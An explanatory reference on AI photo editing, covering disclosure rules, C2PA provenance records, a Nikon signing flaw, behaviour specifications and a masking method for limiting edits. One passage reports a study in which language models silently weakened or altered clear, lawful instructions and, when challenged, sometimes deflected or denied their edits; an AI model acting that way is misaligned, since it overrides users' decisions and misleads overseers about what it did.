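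Lawmakers defended these rules largely as a way to protect young people's body image, but the disclaimer experiments mostly don't support that rationale. The notices may still be worthwhile for consumers, because a buyer who sees smooth skin in a face-cream advertisement deserves to know whether the cream or the software produced it.

LeeYouk notes that California's act requires AI companies to embed hidden disclosures but only to offer users a visible one. A user who wants to mislead people can decline the visible disclosure. The companies must also provide a free tool for checking whether their system produced a file. Under a 2025 amendment, these duties begin in August 2026, and from January 2027 large platforms must show the origin data they find in files.

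China's rules cover more of the steps between the AI tool and the viewer. Regulations from 2023 already required conspicuous labels from services that generate faces or significantly alter someone's identifying features. The 2025 measures also require users to declare AI content when they post it, and platforms to check files for hidden labels. Platforms must distinguish confirmed AI-generated content from possible or suspected cases.

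That distinction is useful because viewers can see how sure the platform is that AI was involved. But even if the platform is certain, viewers still may not know whether AI changed the background or the face.

### The case against labelling every correction

Since software processes every digital photo, a platform that labelled every correction would have to label nearly everything. Suppose software has corrected 1,000 photos and also changed a face in 10 of them. If every photo carries the same label, a labelled photo has a 1 percent chance of showing a changed face. If the platform instead tries to label only changed faces, and labels 8 of the 10 plus 8 other photos by mistake, the chance is 50 percent. Two photos with changed faces go unlabelled, but viewers have a reason to look closely at the labelled ones.

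Too many labels can also help people who want to dismiss real evidence. LeeYouk describes the "liar's dividend", in which someone escapes responsibility by claiming that authentic footage looks like AI. If a phone only reduced the noise in a protest video, labeling the video would support such a claim.

Creators would have reason to avoid the label too. One creator whom LeeYouk interviewed did not disclose using AI to extend magazine images to fit a layout, because the creator considered the edit minor and expected viewers to scroll past anything labelled as AI. Another described an animator who faced a backlash after using AI to adjust colours. If a platform gives a colour adjustment the same label as a face replacement, some creators will hide both.

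The opposing argument is that companies decide which edits are minor, and their judgement has been poor. Tinder, for example, thought its tool preserved people's looks. If viewers never learn about minor edits, mistakes may go unnoticed outside the company.

A platform can avoid much of this problem by telling the uploader what it changed. A short note before posting, such as "we reduced noise and brightened two faces", would not make viewers distrust the picture or trust unlabelled ones more. The uploader is also far more likely than a viewer to spot a mistake, because she usually has the original and often knows the people in it.

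Instagram already does something similar for edits made elsewhere. According to Sunnetci, it has begun warning creators before they publish if their files contain signs of AI use. Platforms should be able to report their own edits more easily, since they don't have to detect them.

Viewers would soon ignore notes about every resized or compressed copy, so the platform could report only changes meant to make the picture look different. The post's details could list these changes, including small corrections, for viewers who want to know about them. If an edit changes an expression or facial feature, a visible label should name the change, because the uploader may be happy with an edit that misleads everyone else.

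## How C2PA records an edit

A label can name an edit only if someone recorded it. A photo often passes through several companies' software before viewers see it, so each company needs a way to add to the record and check what others added. The C2PA standard is the main attempt to provide this. C2PA's *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026) reports that more than 500 members and over 6,000 affiliates support it.

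C2PA's white paper *Use of Content Credentials to identity synthetic and non-synthetic content* (30 July 2026) explains how to record AI edits under version 2.4 of the specification. It is guidance for developers, and the specification takes precedence if the two conflict.

### How software builds and signs a record

When a phone with C2PA support takes a photo, its software builds the record in five steps:

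1. It writes assertions, which are statements about the file, such as how the photo came into existence.
2. It computes a hash of the photo and stores it in another assertion.
3. It writes a claim, which lists the assertions along with a hash of each.
4. It signs the claim with a secret key.
5. It packs the assertions, the claim and the signature into a manifest and embeds the manifest in the file.

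A hash is a number computed from data, and changing even one pixel of a photo will almost certainly change its hash. C2PA's implementation guidance recommends the SHA-256 algorithm, which produces a 256-bit hash for a file of any size. To check a photo, software computes the hash again and compares it with the stored one. It skips the manifest's bytes because the hash is stored there and can't be part of the data it covers.

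If someone edits the teeth in a signed photo, the photo no longer matches the hash stored in its manifest. If the editor replaces that hash, the assertion containing it no longer matches its own hash in the claim. Correcting the claim then breaks the signature, and only someone with the secret key can make a new signature that passes as the phone's. The editor can still delete the whole manifest or sign a replacement with a different key.

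Viewers therefore need to know whose key signed the file. According to C2PA (2025), the system uses X.509 certificates, the kind websites use to prove their identity to browsers. C2PA keeps a Trust List of authorities that issue certificates for hardware and software. Version 2.0, released in January 2024, dropped the standard's fields for identifying the people involved. So a valid record can show which company's editing app signed the file, but usually not who was using the app.

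### How an edited file refers to its earlier version

When an editing app opens a signed photo and exports a changed one, it adds a second manifest and keeps the first. The new manifest lists the earlier version as its parent ingredient. C2PA calls a picture pasted into another a "component" and a prompt or reference image given to an AI model an "input". After several edits, the file contains a chain of manifests that leads back to the camera.

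Only the newest manifest's hash can match the current file, because the older hashes belong to versions whose pixels have since changed. C2PA acknowledges in version 2.3 of its specification, published in December 2025, that software cannot check those older hashes. Software can still check that the older signatures are valid and that nobody has rewritten the older assertions. So a viewer can confirm that a phone signed some photo, but has to trust the editing app to have named the right photo as the parent.

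A manifest can include a thumbnail of the file as it was when the software signed it. C2PA's *Content Credentials*, version 2.2 of the specification, recommends making a thumbnail for a parent file that doesn't have one. Viewers can then compare the versions themselves, at least for changes large enough to see at that size.

### The names for edits

Software describes each edit as an action. Version 2.2, from May 2025, lists about 30 standard actions for media, and the 2026 white paper still uses the main ones. These matter most for photos:

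| Action | What it covers | Does the definition classify it? |
|---|---|---|
| `created` | A new file, such as a fresh photo | No |
| `opened` | An existing file that becomes the parent | No |
| `cropped` | Cutting away part of the picture | No |
| `adjustedColor` | Tone, saturation and similar changes | No |
| `filtered` | Filters and styles | No |
| `enhanced` | Noise reduction, sharpening and similar changes | Non-editorial |
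| `transcoded` | Re-encoding, including at a lower resolution | Non-editorial |
| `edited` | Any other change to the content | Editorial |
| `unknown` | A change that the software can't specify | No |

Older records may use `color_adjustments`, which C2PA has replaced with `adjustedColor`. Companies can also define their own actions, such as one for changing teeth. These can be much more precise, but other companies' software may be unable to display them.

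An editorial change alters the "intent or meaning" of the content. This is close to the distinction between alteration and correction. Leaving crops unclassified is sensible, since trimming some sky rarely changes a picture's meaning, but cropping out Vanessa Nakate did. The definition doesn't mention appearance, though, so a company that adds teeth to a smile could argue that the photo still means the same thing and record the change as `enhanced`. The examples given for `enhanced`, noise reduction and sharpening, weaken that argument but don't rule it out.

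A list of actions may be incomplete. The signer can set the `allActionsIncluded` field to true to state that it performed no others. If the field is missing or false, anyone reading the record may assume that there were more. Since version 2.3, C2PA has recommended that signers always set the field to true or false. This recommendation is valuable because it is easier to hold a company accountable for falsely stating that a list is complete than for leaving out an entry.

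### The source types

An action can also have a `digitalSourceType`, which indicates whether the content came from a camera, a person's edits or an AI model. Most of the values are from IPTC, a news-metadata body. The definitions below paraphrase IPTC (2024).

| Value | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `digitalCapture` | A camera or recorder captured it from real life |
| `computationalCapture` | A device captured several frames and merged them automatically without generative AI |
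| `compositeCapture` | Someone or something combined several real captures |
| `humanEdits` | People changed it with non-generative tools |
| `algorithmicallyEnhanced` | An algorithm corrected it without changing the main content |
| `compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia` | Generative AI edited, corrected or enhanced it |
| `trainedAlgorithmicMedia` | Generative AI created it |

The reunion portrait shows how coarse these values can be. If the phone merged the brothers' best frames without generative AI, `computationalCapture` would be correct, but the phone could give the same value to an ordinary photo made by merging frames to reduce noise. `compositeCapture` also fits and would be a better warning to the aunt, though it wouldn't show whose face came from another frame.

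The white paper doesn't give a value for non-generative machine-learning enhancement, which YouTube said it used on Shorts. The closest fit is an `enhanced` action with the value `algorithmicallyEnhanced`, since IPTC's examples are sharpening and noise reduction. IPTC also requires that a human "initiated or configured" the change. Rick Beato and Rhett Shull didn't ask for the enhancement, but YouTube's engineers presumably configured the software, so the value is probably correct. It would be wrong for any clip where the processing warped someone's ears, if that counts as changing the main content.

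YouTube could also leave out the source type, which is optional for most actions. The white paper requires at least one later action or ingredient to have it, but that rule applies to edits by generative AI. Without a source type, `enhanced` could refer to an edit by either a neural network or a simple sharpening formula. The record would still show that someone had processed the clip, which Shull had to work out by comparing two uploads.

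### Why the enhancement example has the wrong-looking value

The white paper is inconsistent about photos that generative AI has enhanced. In its table, `trainedAlgorithmicMedia` is only for files that a model made without using existing media as its main input, and enhanced photos get `compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia`. But in its example of an enhancement, the software opens an existing file and then records an `enhanced` action with the value `trainedAlgorithmicMedia`. In a later example, where AI removes a tree from a picture, the `edited` action has the composite value.

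C2PA does not explain this. The most likely reason is that the value can describe either a whole file or a single step. The table describes files, but on an action the value may only mean that generative AI carried out that step, and C2PA's announcement of the paper does describe an "AI usage indicator" for each action. The white paper's example of placing an AI-generated element into a picture fits this interpretation, because the value there matches the added element and not the finished picture, but the tree example doesn't fit.

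An older definition may also have influenced the example. IPTC's *NewsCodes Concept* (2023) defined the composite value as compositing AI-made media with other media, which fits a pasted-in background better than a photo sharpened all over by a model. By September 2024, IPTC had renamed the value "Edited using Generative AI" and widened it to include correction and enhancement. Someone using the older definition could reasonably have avoided the composite value when writing the example, though the choice could also have been a mistake.

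The choice can affect what viewers see. If a platform's software searches records for `trainedAlgorithmicMedia` without checking which action it belongs to, it will label an enhanced portrait as fully AI-generated. Meta's first label caused a similar problem, upsetting photographers who had made minor edits. Developers should follow the table when they write records and check how the oldest version began when they read them, because a file that starts with a camera's `created` action is a real photo whatever happened to it later.

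### Recording the model and the prompt

The specification also has an AI-disclosure assertion that describes the model that made a change. Only the type of model is mandatory. A signer can add the model's name, a link that identifies it, its scientific field and the level of human oversight (the white paper's example value is "prompt_guided"). The assertion must be attached to a particular action or ingredient, so a record can connect one model to the edit of the teeth and another to the edit of the background.

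Naming the model in a photo's record would help people trace errors. If users found that one version of an enhancer added teeth to closed mouths, a dating app could search for every photo whose record lists that version. But the model's name alone would not show how the model changed a given face.

The prompt may be more useful for questions of consent. A signer can store it as an input ingredient, along with any reference images and settings. "Give me a wide smile" and "enhance this photo" might both lead a tool to generate the same teeth, but only the first user requested that change. The standard actions don't distinguish edits the uploader requested from edits the platform made on its own, although a company could record the difference in a custom field. Prompts can also contain private information, so the white paper advises getting the writer's consent before storing them.

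### Regions of interest

A signer can mark the altered area with what C2PA calls a region of interest. In a photo this is a rectangle, circle or polygon, and in a video the signer can add a time range. In the white paper's example, AI replaced a speaker's face between 32.5 and 47 seconds, inside a rectangle covering 30 percent of the frame's width and 45 percent of its height. A viewing app could draw a box around the face during those seconds. A region can also identify a single audio track or a passage of text.

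The white paper recommends recording the edited region whenever AI changes only part of a file, but lets signers omit it because some tools don't work on clearly defined areas. This exception matters because most image-editing models regenerate the whole picture. If a model changes the teeth and also softens the skin, a box around only the mouth would lead viewers to think the cheeks were unedited. An honest signer would mark the whole photo, or paste only the new mouth onto the original before signing.

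If the record doesn't specify which region was edited, Docs.rs' *c2pa 0.79.5*, the documentation for an open-source C2PA toolkit, says to assume that anything might have changed. Apps that display records should follow this advice, because many viewers would probably take a missing region to mean that nothing important changed.

### One portrait with three manifests

Suppose a man photographs himself smiling with his mouth closed. His phone signs the photo, which is 4,000 pixels wide and 3,000 high. He cuts off the sides in an editing app, leaving 2,400 by 3,000 pixels, and uploads it to a dating app. The dating app shrinks it to 1,080 by 1,350, brightens it and uses generative AI to open his mouth and add teeth. If all three companies sign accurately, the file will contain these manifests:

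| | Phone | Editing app | Dating app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | None | The phone's photo | The cropped photo |
| Actions | `created` | `opened`, `cropped` | `opened`, `resized`, `adjustedColor`, `edited` |
| Source types | `computationalCapture` | `humanEdits` for the crop | `algorithmicallyEnhanced` for the brightening, `compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia` for the teeth |
| Altered region | None | None | The mouth |
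| AI disclosure | None | None | The model that made the teeth |
| Hash | Of the original photo | Of the cropped photo | Of the published photo |

The dating app can give the mouth's position in pixels or percentages. If the mouth is 200 pixels wide and starts 1,100 pixels from the left edge of the cropped photo, it starts 45.8 percent of the way across and takes up 8.3 percent of the width. After the app shrinks the photo, the mouth starts at pixel 495 and is 90 pixels wide, but the percentages are the same. The white paper therefore recommends percentages for files that someone may resize later.

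Someone who saw this photo on the dating app could learn that the man cropped it himself and that the app changed his mouth with AI. The thumbnail of the cropped version could confirm the change to his mouth. If the thumbnail was 256 pixels wide, his mouth would be about 21 pixels across, which is enough to see that it was closed.

The example assumes the dating app knows it added teeth. Tinder apparently didn't know its own edits had done this. A company in that position would probably record `adjustedColor` and `enhanced`, state that the list was complete, and sign a false record in good faith. C2PA can preserve a company's description of an edit, but the company has to find out what its model did.

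### When the platform signs nothing

If the dating app changes the photo and leaves the two older manifests in the file, the stored hash no longer matches. Software that checks the photo will report the mismatch, which at least warns viewers that something happened after the crop. But shrinking the photo without changing the teeth would have caused the same mismatch, and people who see this warning on every resized picture will soon ignore it.

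More often, platforms remove the record when they process a file, and the photo then looks like one that never had a record. Viewers can no longer learn from the record that the teeth are false or that a camera took the photo, so the man can't easily prove that he and his photo are real.

C2PA's implementation guidance describes two methods that may recover the older record if it was already stored in an online repository. In the first, the software puts an invisible watermark in the picture with an identifier that leads to the record. In the second, it computes a fingerprint, a summary of how the picture looks. Unlike a hash, a fingerprint stays roughly the same when someone resizes or compresses the file.

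That tolerance is a problem for small edits to faces. If the man's mouth was 80 pixels high in the cropped photo, it covered 16,000 of 7.2 million pixels, or about 0.2 percent. A fingerprint that is unaffected by compression may well be unaffected by a change to the teeth too, and so match the record for the cropped photo, which lists no AI edits. An app that displayed this record beside the altered portrait would wrongly suggest that AI had not changed the teeth. C2PA recommends that a person review any match from a fingerprint, and in this case the reviewer should compare the two pictures side by side.

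### What signers can leave out or remove

A signer can describe an edit wrongly or omit it, and the signature will still be valid. The signature proves only that whoever had the key signed those statements and that nobody has changed them since. The Android Authority reviewer's unexplained extra photo, which the Pixel 10 recorded as a plain camera shot, may be an example.

Signers also don't have to vouch for everything in a manifest. C2PA separates assertions the signer created from those it gathered from elsewhere, and attributes only the first kind to the signer. A platform could put its list of edits among the gathered assertions. An app that displays the record should show this difference, or viewers will assume that the platform vouches for the whole list.

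The standard allows later signers to remove some assertions from earlier manifests, for instance to hide where a photo was taken. They must record what kind of assertion they removed, and they may not remove the list of actions or the hash. But C2PA also accepts in its guidance that a publisher may sometimes have reason to replace the entire history with its own details. The protection for the list of actions is therefore weaker than it looks, because a company can hide an edit by discarding the manifest that records it.

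A photo can mislead even when its record is accurate. For example, a man can pose with a borrowed car as if he owned it and sign the unedited photo.

### Nikon's signed pug

Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6 III camera on 27 August 2025. PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025) reports that the company suspended the service nine days later. The photographer Adam Horshack had found that the camera's multiple-exposure mode, which combines several pictures into one, would accept an unsigned picture and sign the result.

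Over the next few weeks, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), he generated a picture of a pug flying an airliner, converted it to Nikon's raw format and inserted it into a file from a second Z6 III that could not sign photos. When he used that file in a multiple exposure on his signing camera, the camera signed a pixel-for-pixel copy of the picture as its own photo.

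Nikon revoked all the certificates it had issued, so honest photographers also lost the proof attached to their pictures. But cameras that already had a certificate could keep signing until their owners connected them to Nikon's service, and the available checking tools did not check for revoked certificates by default. When Horshack made a tool run this check, it correctly rejected his pictures. He asked the developers of one widely used tool to turn the check on by default.

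The flaw was in one camera mode, not in C2PA's cryptography, so other cameras may not have a similar one. But the case shows how much C2PA depends on software outside the signature. The camera has to identify where its pixels came from, and the viewer's software has to check which certificates are still valid.

Sony has tried to close a simpler loophole, photographing a fake picture on a screen. Its *Camera Authenticity Solution* can verify that the camera captured a three-dimensional subject and not a flat display. That would catch someone who photographed the pug on a monitor, but it isn't designed to catch someone who feeds a digital file into the camera, as Horshack did.

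### Which cameras and platforms take part

So far, signing is most common in phones, such as Google's Pixel 10, and professional cameras. Sony offers signing to photographers and news organisations, but as of December 2026 the photographers' version covers only still images. In May 2026, Canon began offering a system for news organisations in Europe, the Middle East and Africa that works with two cameras, the EOS R1 and EOS R5 Mark II (Canon, 2026).

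C2PA support has been slower to reach video than photos. Version 2.3 of the standard added support for live streams. Sony launched the first professional C2PA video camera for journalism in 2025, according to *Extending trust into live video with C2PA* (2026), a blog post by the video-security company Irdeto, but most people who post clips of their friends don't own such a camera.

Apple's Reference Image has a similar purpose. When the feature appeared in a test version of iOS, PetaPixel's *Apple Seems to Be Making an iPhone Photo Authentication Feature* (2026) reported that the phone sends the image and its sensor data to Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers for authentication. A photographer who uses the feature relies on Apple both to make the camera and to authenticate the picture.

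Platforms are the weaker part of the chain. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight platforms. Only YouTube gave viewers any information about the video's origin, and it did so in the description. The audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues had slightly better results, since most uploads with standard AI signals received a label. But a platform can delete the record after using it to add a label, so a label does not show that the history survived.

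Both tests cover AI-generated content, so they can't show how often a platform keeps the record of a real photo with a small edit. That case is harder because the platform has to preserve the camera's manifest and add its own. Someone could test it with fairly little work by uploading signed photos, downloading them again, and checking which manifests remain and whether the platform has listed its own changes.

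Since 2024, YouTube has shown a "Captured with a camera" disclosure for some videos with C2PA records, in a section called "How this content was made" (PetaPixel, *YouTube’s New Content Credentials Point Toward a More Transparent Future*, 2024). If YouTube sharpened such a clip after reading its record, the disclosure would still be true, since a camera did capture the clip. But viewers might think the faces look as the camera recorded them. YouTube could avoid this by listing its own processing in the same section.

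### Why the EU code asks for a watermark as well

The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content asks providers to mark content in two machine-readable layers, with both signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. The code's first draft, from December 2025, stated that no single technique could meet all four requirements.

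Signed metadata can contain a detailed history, and any tampering with it is detectable. But the history disappears if someone takes a screenshot or uploads the file to a platform that strips it. A watermark is part of the pixels, so a good one can survive compression, resizing and some cropping, but it can't hold much data. A 64-bit watermark could give a different number to each of about 18 billion billion files, but it has room for only eight ordinary letters, too few to describe how a person's face was edited.

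The layers work best together if the watermark leads to a stored copy of the signed record. Someone who finds the man's altered portrait on another website could then use the watermark to retrieve the dating app's manifest and learn that his teeth were edited. A watermark that indicates only that AI was involved would be less useful, because it wouldn't distinguish new teeth from any other AI edit the provider has to mark.

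A determined person may be able to remove a watermark, or copy it from one picture into another so that the second appears to have the first one's history. C2PA suggests storing a fingerprint of the picture in the signed record to detect copying, since a picture of a different scene would not match it. The fingerprint won't reliably catch a small change to the same portrait.

Adding a watermark changes the pixels, so a provider has to finish the edit and insert the watermark before it computes the hash and signs the record. If it inserts the watermark last, the hash will no longer match the file, and the record will fail the first check.

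## Writing rules for an editing system

A behaviour specification is a written statement of what a system should do by default, what it should do on request, and what it should never do. Before editing software makes any edits, someone at the company has to decide which ones it should make and write that decision down so that engineers can train and test for it. A provenance record comes later and describes an edit the software has already made.

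Developers of language models already publish such documents, though *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) found little independent guidance on writing them. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), they help outsiders tell whether a behaviour is a bug or a feature. Tinder's help page ruled out changes to facial features, so Jeni Rubin's new teeth were clearly a bug. YouTube hadn't told creators that it was processing Shorts, so Rick Beato couldn't know whether the strange look of his hair was a fault or intended.

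### Five things to settle

A first draft for a photo editor could be quite short:

1. If nobody asked for an edit, make only the changes needed to store and show the file.
2. An instruction covers what it names and whatever has to change along with it.
3. Ask first if likely readings of the instruction would give someone noticeably different looks, or if the edit would change the looks of anyone but the user.
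4. Unless the user names the change, leave people's features, expressions, skin tone and body shape alone, and never invent writing.
5. Afterwards, tell the user what changed, including anything that changed by mistake.

The second rule needs the words "has to" because they limit extra changes to those the requested edit requires. If a user removes a man from a beach photo, his shadow has to go too. If a user adds a hat, it has to cover some hair, but the edit doesn't require smoothing anyone's skin. An engineer can apply the rule by checking whether the picture would look broken without the extra change.

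OpenAI has a useful standard for wording. One reader should be able to use the rule to answer a realistic request, and a second reader should be able to tell whether the answer follows it. "Keep portraits natural" fails because one engineer would allow light smoothing and another wouldn't. The fourth rule is better, though people could still argue about whether a spot counts as a feature. If the user has asked for retouching, the retouchers' convention of removing only what would soon heal anyway could settle most of those arguments.

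Each rule also needs a strength. OpenAI separates hard rules, which no user or developer can override, from two kinds of default. An explicit instruction can override either kind, but context alone can override only the weaker kind, which OpenAI calls guidelines. The rule about cropping could be a guideline, since someone preparing a passport photo wants a passport crop. The rule about faces should be a stronger default, because otherwise a request for a "professional" photo might be enough to justify slimming someone's jaw. A ban on sexual images of real people without their consent should be a hard rule.

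### What OpenAI has published

The closest published rule to "change only what I asked for" is in the October 2025 Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI's models should behave (OpenAI, 2025). Under "Avoid overstepping", OpenAI tells models that are transforming text, for instance by translating or reformatting it, to change only what they were asked to change. The section mentions only text, and its examples are computer code, so applying the rule to photos extends it.

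In the example, someone asks for type annotations (notes on what kind of data each variable holds) in a function that finds the smallest number in a list. The function probably has a bug. It starts from zero, so it returns zero whenever every number in the list is positive. The model should add the annotations and leave the bug alone. If it is answering in a chat, rather than producing output that another program will use directly, it should also point out the bug.

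By analogy, a photo editor that detects red-eye while brightening a portrait should offer to remove it. But when a dating app automatically sends profile photos to a model, the user isn't chatting with the model, so the app would have to pass the offer on.

The overstepping rule also offers users little protection against the app itself. It is a default that developers or users can override, and OpenAI ranks developers' instructions above users'. A dating app could tell the model to flatter every face, in a message the user never sees. OpenAI acknowledges that the Model Spec describes the model and not the entire product. A company that builds on someone else's model needs its own specification, which should cover the instructions it sends the model.

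OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. The guidance now follows five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the two editions similar in philosophy and practice.

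In a passage Mowshowitz quotes from the new edition, OpenAI warns that a model which follows instructions only literally fails in cases its users didn't anticipate. But it also objects to a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because this replaces the person's judgement with the model's. The model may point out something the user might regret, but it shouldn't treat its own prediction as the user's decision. An editor could therefore suggest smoothing the skin in a portrait, but it shouldn't do so unasked just because it predicts the user would eventually request it.

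A user's history can improve an editing system's suggestions. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on using conversations and memories to understand people's preferences. According to Mowshowitz's summary, models should not overgeneralise from this history or let it override the details of a request. For example, a user who had her skin smoothed in a photo for a party invitation may not want the same edit to her passport photo.

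OpenAI also changed its rule on side effects from a hard rule to a default that users can explicitly override. In the 2025 edition, OpenAI asked models to prefer actions that are easy to reverse and don't disrupt users or non-users, and suggested backups, trial runs and a record of what the model did. OpenAI had things like deleted emails in mind, but a photo editor can take the same precautions by saving the original, showing a preview and listing its edits. A friend in the picture is a non-user, so it would be odd if the user could waive that friend's protection.

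### Rules at Anthropic, Google, Adobe and Meta

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies more on character than on rules, and Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's update has widened this contrast. Under the constitution, Claude should interpret instructions "neither too literally nor too liberally". This is good advice, but two sensible people could follow it and still disagree about whether to whiten the teeth in a professional portrait.

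Under Google's 2020 design guidelines, face retouching is off by default until the user turns it on. Google's separate policy on prohibited uses of generative AI bans impersonating people to deceive others and making intimate images without consent. Adobe's guidelines for its generative tools ban content that violates other people's privacy or other rights, and Meta's rules for Instagram cover which AI content needs a label. These usage and posting rules govern the customer's conduct. If a customer asks for a dog to be added to a photo and the model also changes a person's cheekbones, the customer has done nothing wrong, so a complaint about that change has to be based on a rule about the model.

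A model may not follow even a clear rule. OpenAI says its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec, partly because training can't cover every situation. AlShikh (2026), in *I Know Better Than You*, gave 15 language models 145 clear, lawful business requests, such as drafting payment terms that the parties had already negotiated. Two Claude models silently weakened or altered the instructions in 36.2 percent of cases, and the other 13 did so in 5.8 percent.

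These were documents, so the rates don't carry over to photos. When AlShikh challenged the Claude models about 65 of the changes, they admitted substituting their own judgement in 49 cases, and deflected, denied the edit or kept their caveats in 13. To tell users what changed, an editing app would therefore do better to compare the original and edited files itself than to ask the model what it did.

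### Preserve the face or flatter it

This leaves partly open what an editor should do with a face the request doesn't mention. One position is that the editor should preserve people's appearance unless told otherwise, and the other is that it should serve the user's likely wish to look good.

One argument for flattering edits is that people expect them from human photographers. A man who books a headshot expects the photographer to remove a shaving cut without asking. OpenAI told its models in 2025 to assume that users have ordinary, reasonable goals and to avoid trivial questions, and most people want to look good in a profile photo. An editing system that makes only the changes users request also favours those who know the vocabulary. Someone who has never heard of fill light can't ask for it, and may conclude that she photographs badly. Asking about every change isn't a solution either,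 since OpenAI warns that frequent requests for confirmation teach people to approve whatever appears.

Defenders of preservation can reply that the photographer has met the customer, can tell the cut from a scar, and usually shows him proofs, while the editing system has only one file and a general idea of what people like. That idea is biased, because the models that score pictures tend to give higher scores to younger and more feminine faces, and editing models have lightened people's skin when users hadn't asked for it. Nearly everyone may want to look good, but people disagree about what that involves, and some like their freckles.

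The two kinds of mistake also have different consequences. Suppose 80 of 100 users would like smoother skin. An editor that preserves faces and offers a retouching button makes those 80 tap it. An editor that smooths by default gives the other 20 a face they didn't want, and if half of them don't notice, ten people publish it without knowing. Avoiding that seems worth 80 taps. The positions agree on red-eye, because almost nobody wants red pupils and removing them also makes the picture more accurate.

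Preservation is therefore the better default, as long as retouching is easy to find. People who want retouching every time should be able to leave it on for their own face.

### Five requests

The suggested answers below are this reference's own illustration and not any company's policy.

| Request | Preserve appearance | Serve the likely wish | Suggested answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Make this brighter" | Brighten the whole photo | Also whiten teeth and lighten the skin under the eyes | Brighten the whole photo without asking | The instruction is clear and a simple formula can carry it out |
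| "Make me look professional" | Change clothes, background and lighting | Also smooth the skin and slim the face | Change clothes, background and lighting, then offer retouching | "Professional" doesn't name any facial feature |
| "Restore my grandmother's torn photo" | Repair the damage and leave any missing features blank | Fill in everything and freshen her skin | Repair the damage, ask for another photo if part of her face is missing, and point out anything invented | The family may come to remember the invented part as hers |
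| "Sharpen this number plate" | Enlarge it and adjust the contrast | Produce a readable number | Enlarge it, adjust the contrast and say which characters remain unclear | A wrong number could implicate an innocent driver |
| "Slim my friend" | Do it, since the user named the change | Do it | Ask whether the friend agreed, and stop if not | The user can't agree on the friend's behalf |

To brighten a photo, the app should add the same amount to every pixel rather than use a generative model. Adding 20 levels to a freckle and to the skin around it keeps the difference between them the same, unless the skin is already close to the maximum of 255. A generative model could remove the freckle.

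The positions differ most on the request "Make me look professional." Occupation prompts were among those that led editing models to lighten skin, and adding a description of the person to the prompt reduced the lightening but didn't eliminate it. Adding a plain jacket is a fair reading of the request, but a stethoscope or a pilot's stripes would imply a qualification that the user may not have. Hair is a borderline case. Offering to tidy a few loose strands seems fine, but changing the texture of someone's hair doesn't.

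If a tear in a photo of someone's grandmother runs through one eye, the software has no original detail there to preserve. It could mirror her other eye, but no face is perfectly symmetrical, so a second photo of her would be better evidence. She may no longer be alive to object, so the relative who remembers her best should check the result. A request to repair the tear doesn't cover colouring the photo or removing her wrinkles.

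If three characters on a blurred number plate each have two plausible readings, the plate fits 2³ = 8 numbers, but a sharpened picture shows only one. In 2025, OpenAI told models to hedge or admit uncertainty when they lack confidence, and to assume good intentions when a user's purpose is unclear. Both instructions apply here, because the user may well be the victim of a hit-and-run, but the app should still decline to invent the characters. The information is missing from the picture, whatever the user wants it for.

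The last request shows that "preserve appearance unless told otherwise" doesn't specify who must give the instruction. OpenAI's 2025 rules tell a model to assume that users have the necessary rights to texts they ask it to transform, partly because the model often has too little context to check. Under the same assumption, a user could have a friend's waist edited without showing that the friend had agreed.

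Asking users whether the friend consented won't stop those who lie, but it will make some honest users think about the friend, which is probably the most a private editing app can achieve. A flat refusal would be simpler and harder to get around, but it would also block edits the friend asked for, as in "slim me down before you post that". If strangers will see the picture, as on a dating app or in an advertisement, the friend should approve the result directly.

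### Copying the original pixels back

Ilyosbekov found that even a prompt that forbids beautification often doesn't protect the rest of a face. Better models may help. OpenAI says in *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) that the new model preserves the subjects of reference photos better than its predecessor. But PhotoWorkout found in *We Ran OpenAI’s New Image Model on Real Photos* that it still regenerates the whole frame.

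An app can enforce the limit itself by keeping only the part of the result that the user asked for. It does this with a mask, a map of which pixels the edit may change, and then composites the two pictures, meaning that it combines them into one. Ilyosbekov's version works in four steps:

1. Software finds 478 landmark points on the face and uses them to draw a mask around the region, such as the nose.
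2. It sends the whole photo and the instruction to the editor.
3. It shifts, rotates and rescales the returned picture to line up with the original, because editors often move the head slightly.
4. It combines the two pictures pixel by pixel.

The formula for the last step is

out = x(1 − w) + ew

where x is the original pixel, e is the edited one and w is the mask's value at that point. Outside the mask w is 0, so the original pixel returns unchanged. Well inside it w is 1, so the edit appears in full. Along the border w changes gradually to hide the seam. If the original pixel there has a brightness of 120, the edited one has 140 and w is 0.25, the result is 120 × 0.75 + 140 × 0.25 = 125.

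The method needs no access to the model's internals, so any app that sends photos to a commercial editor can use it. Some editing software already works similarly. Photoshop's Generative Fill, for example, changes an area the user selects and puts the result on a separate layer.

### The masking experiment

Ilyosbekov first posted the study in August 2026 and later updated it. The updated version compares prompt-only results with masked composites for the five editor configurations and two requests described earlier (a facelift-style change to the jaw and neck, and a nose reshaping). The face detector failed on 11 of the 162 attempted edits, leaving 151 that could be scored. The table gives the median face similarity to the original.

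| Editor | Jaw and neck, prompt only | Jaw and neck, composite | Nose, prompt only | Nose, composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX 3 | 0.960 | 0.966 | 0.813 | 0.790 |
| Nano Banana 2.1 | 0.872 | 0.904 | 0.793 | 0.829 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 0.835 | 0.842 | 0.701 | 0.751 |
| GPT Image 2.6 Sunburst | 0.811 | 0.829 | 0.591 | 0.648 |
| GPT Image 2.6 Flare | 0.802 | 0.832 | 0.690 | 0.701 |

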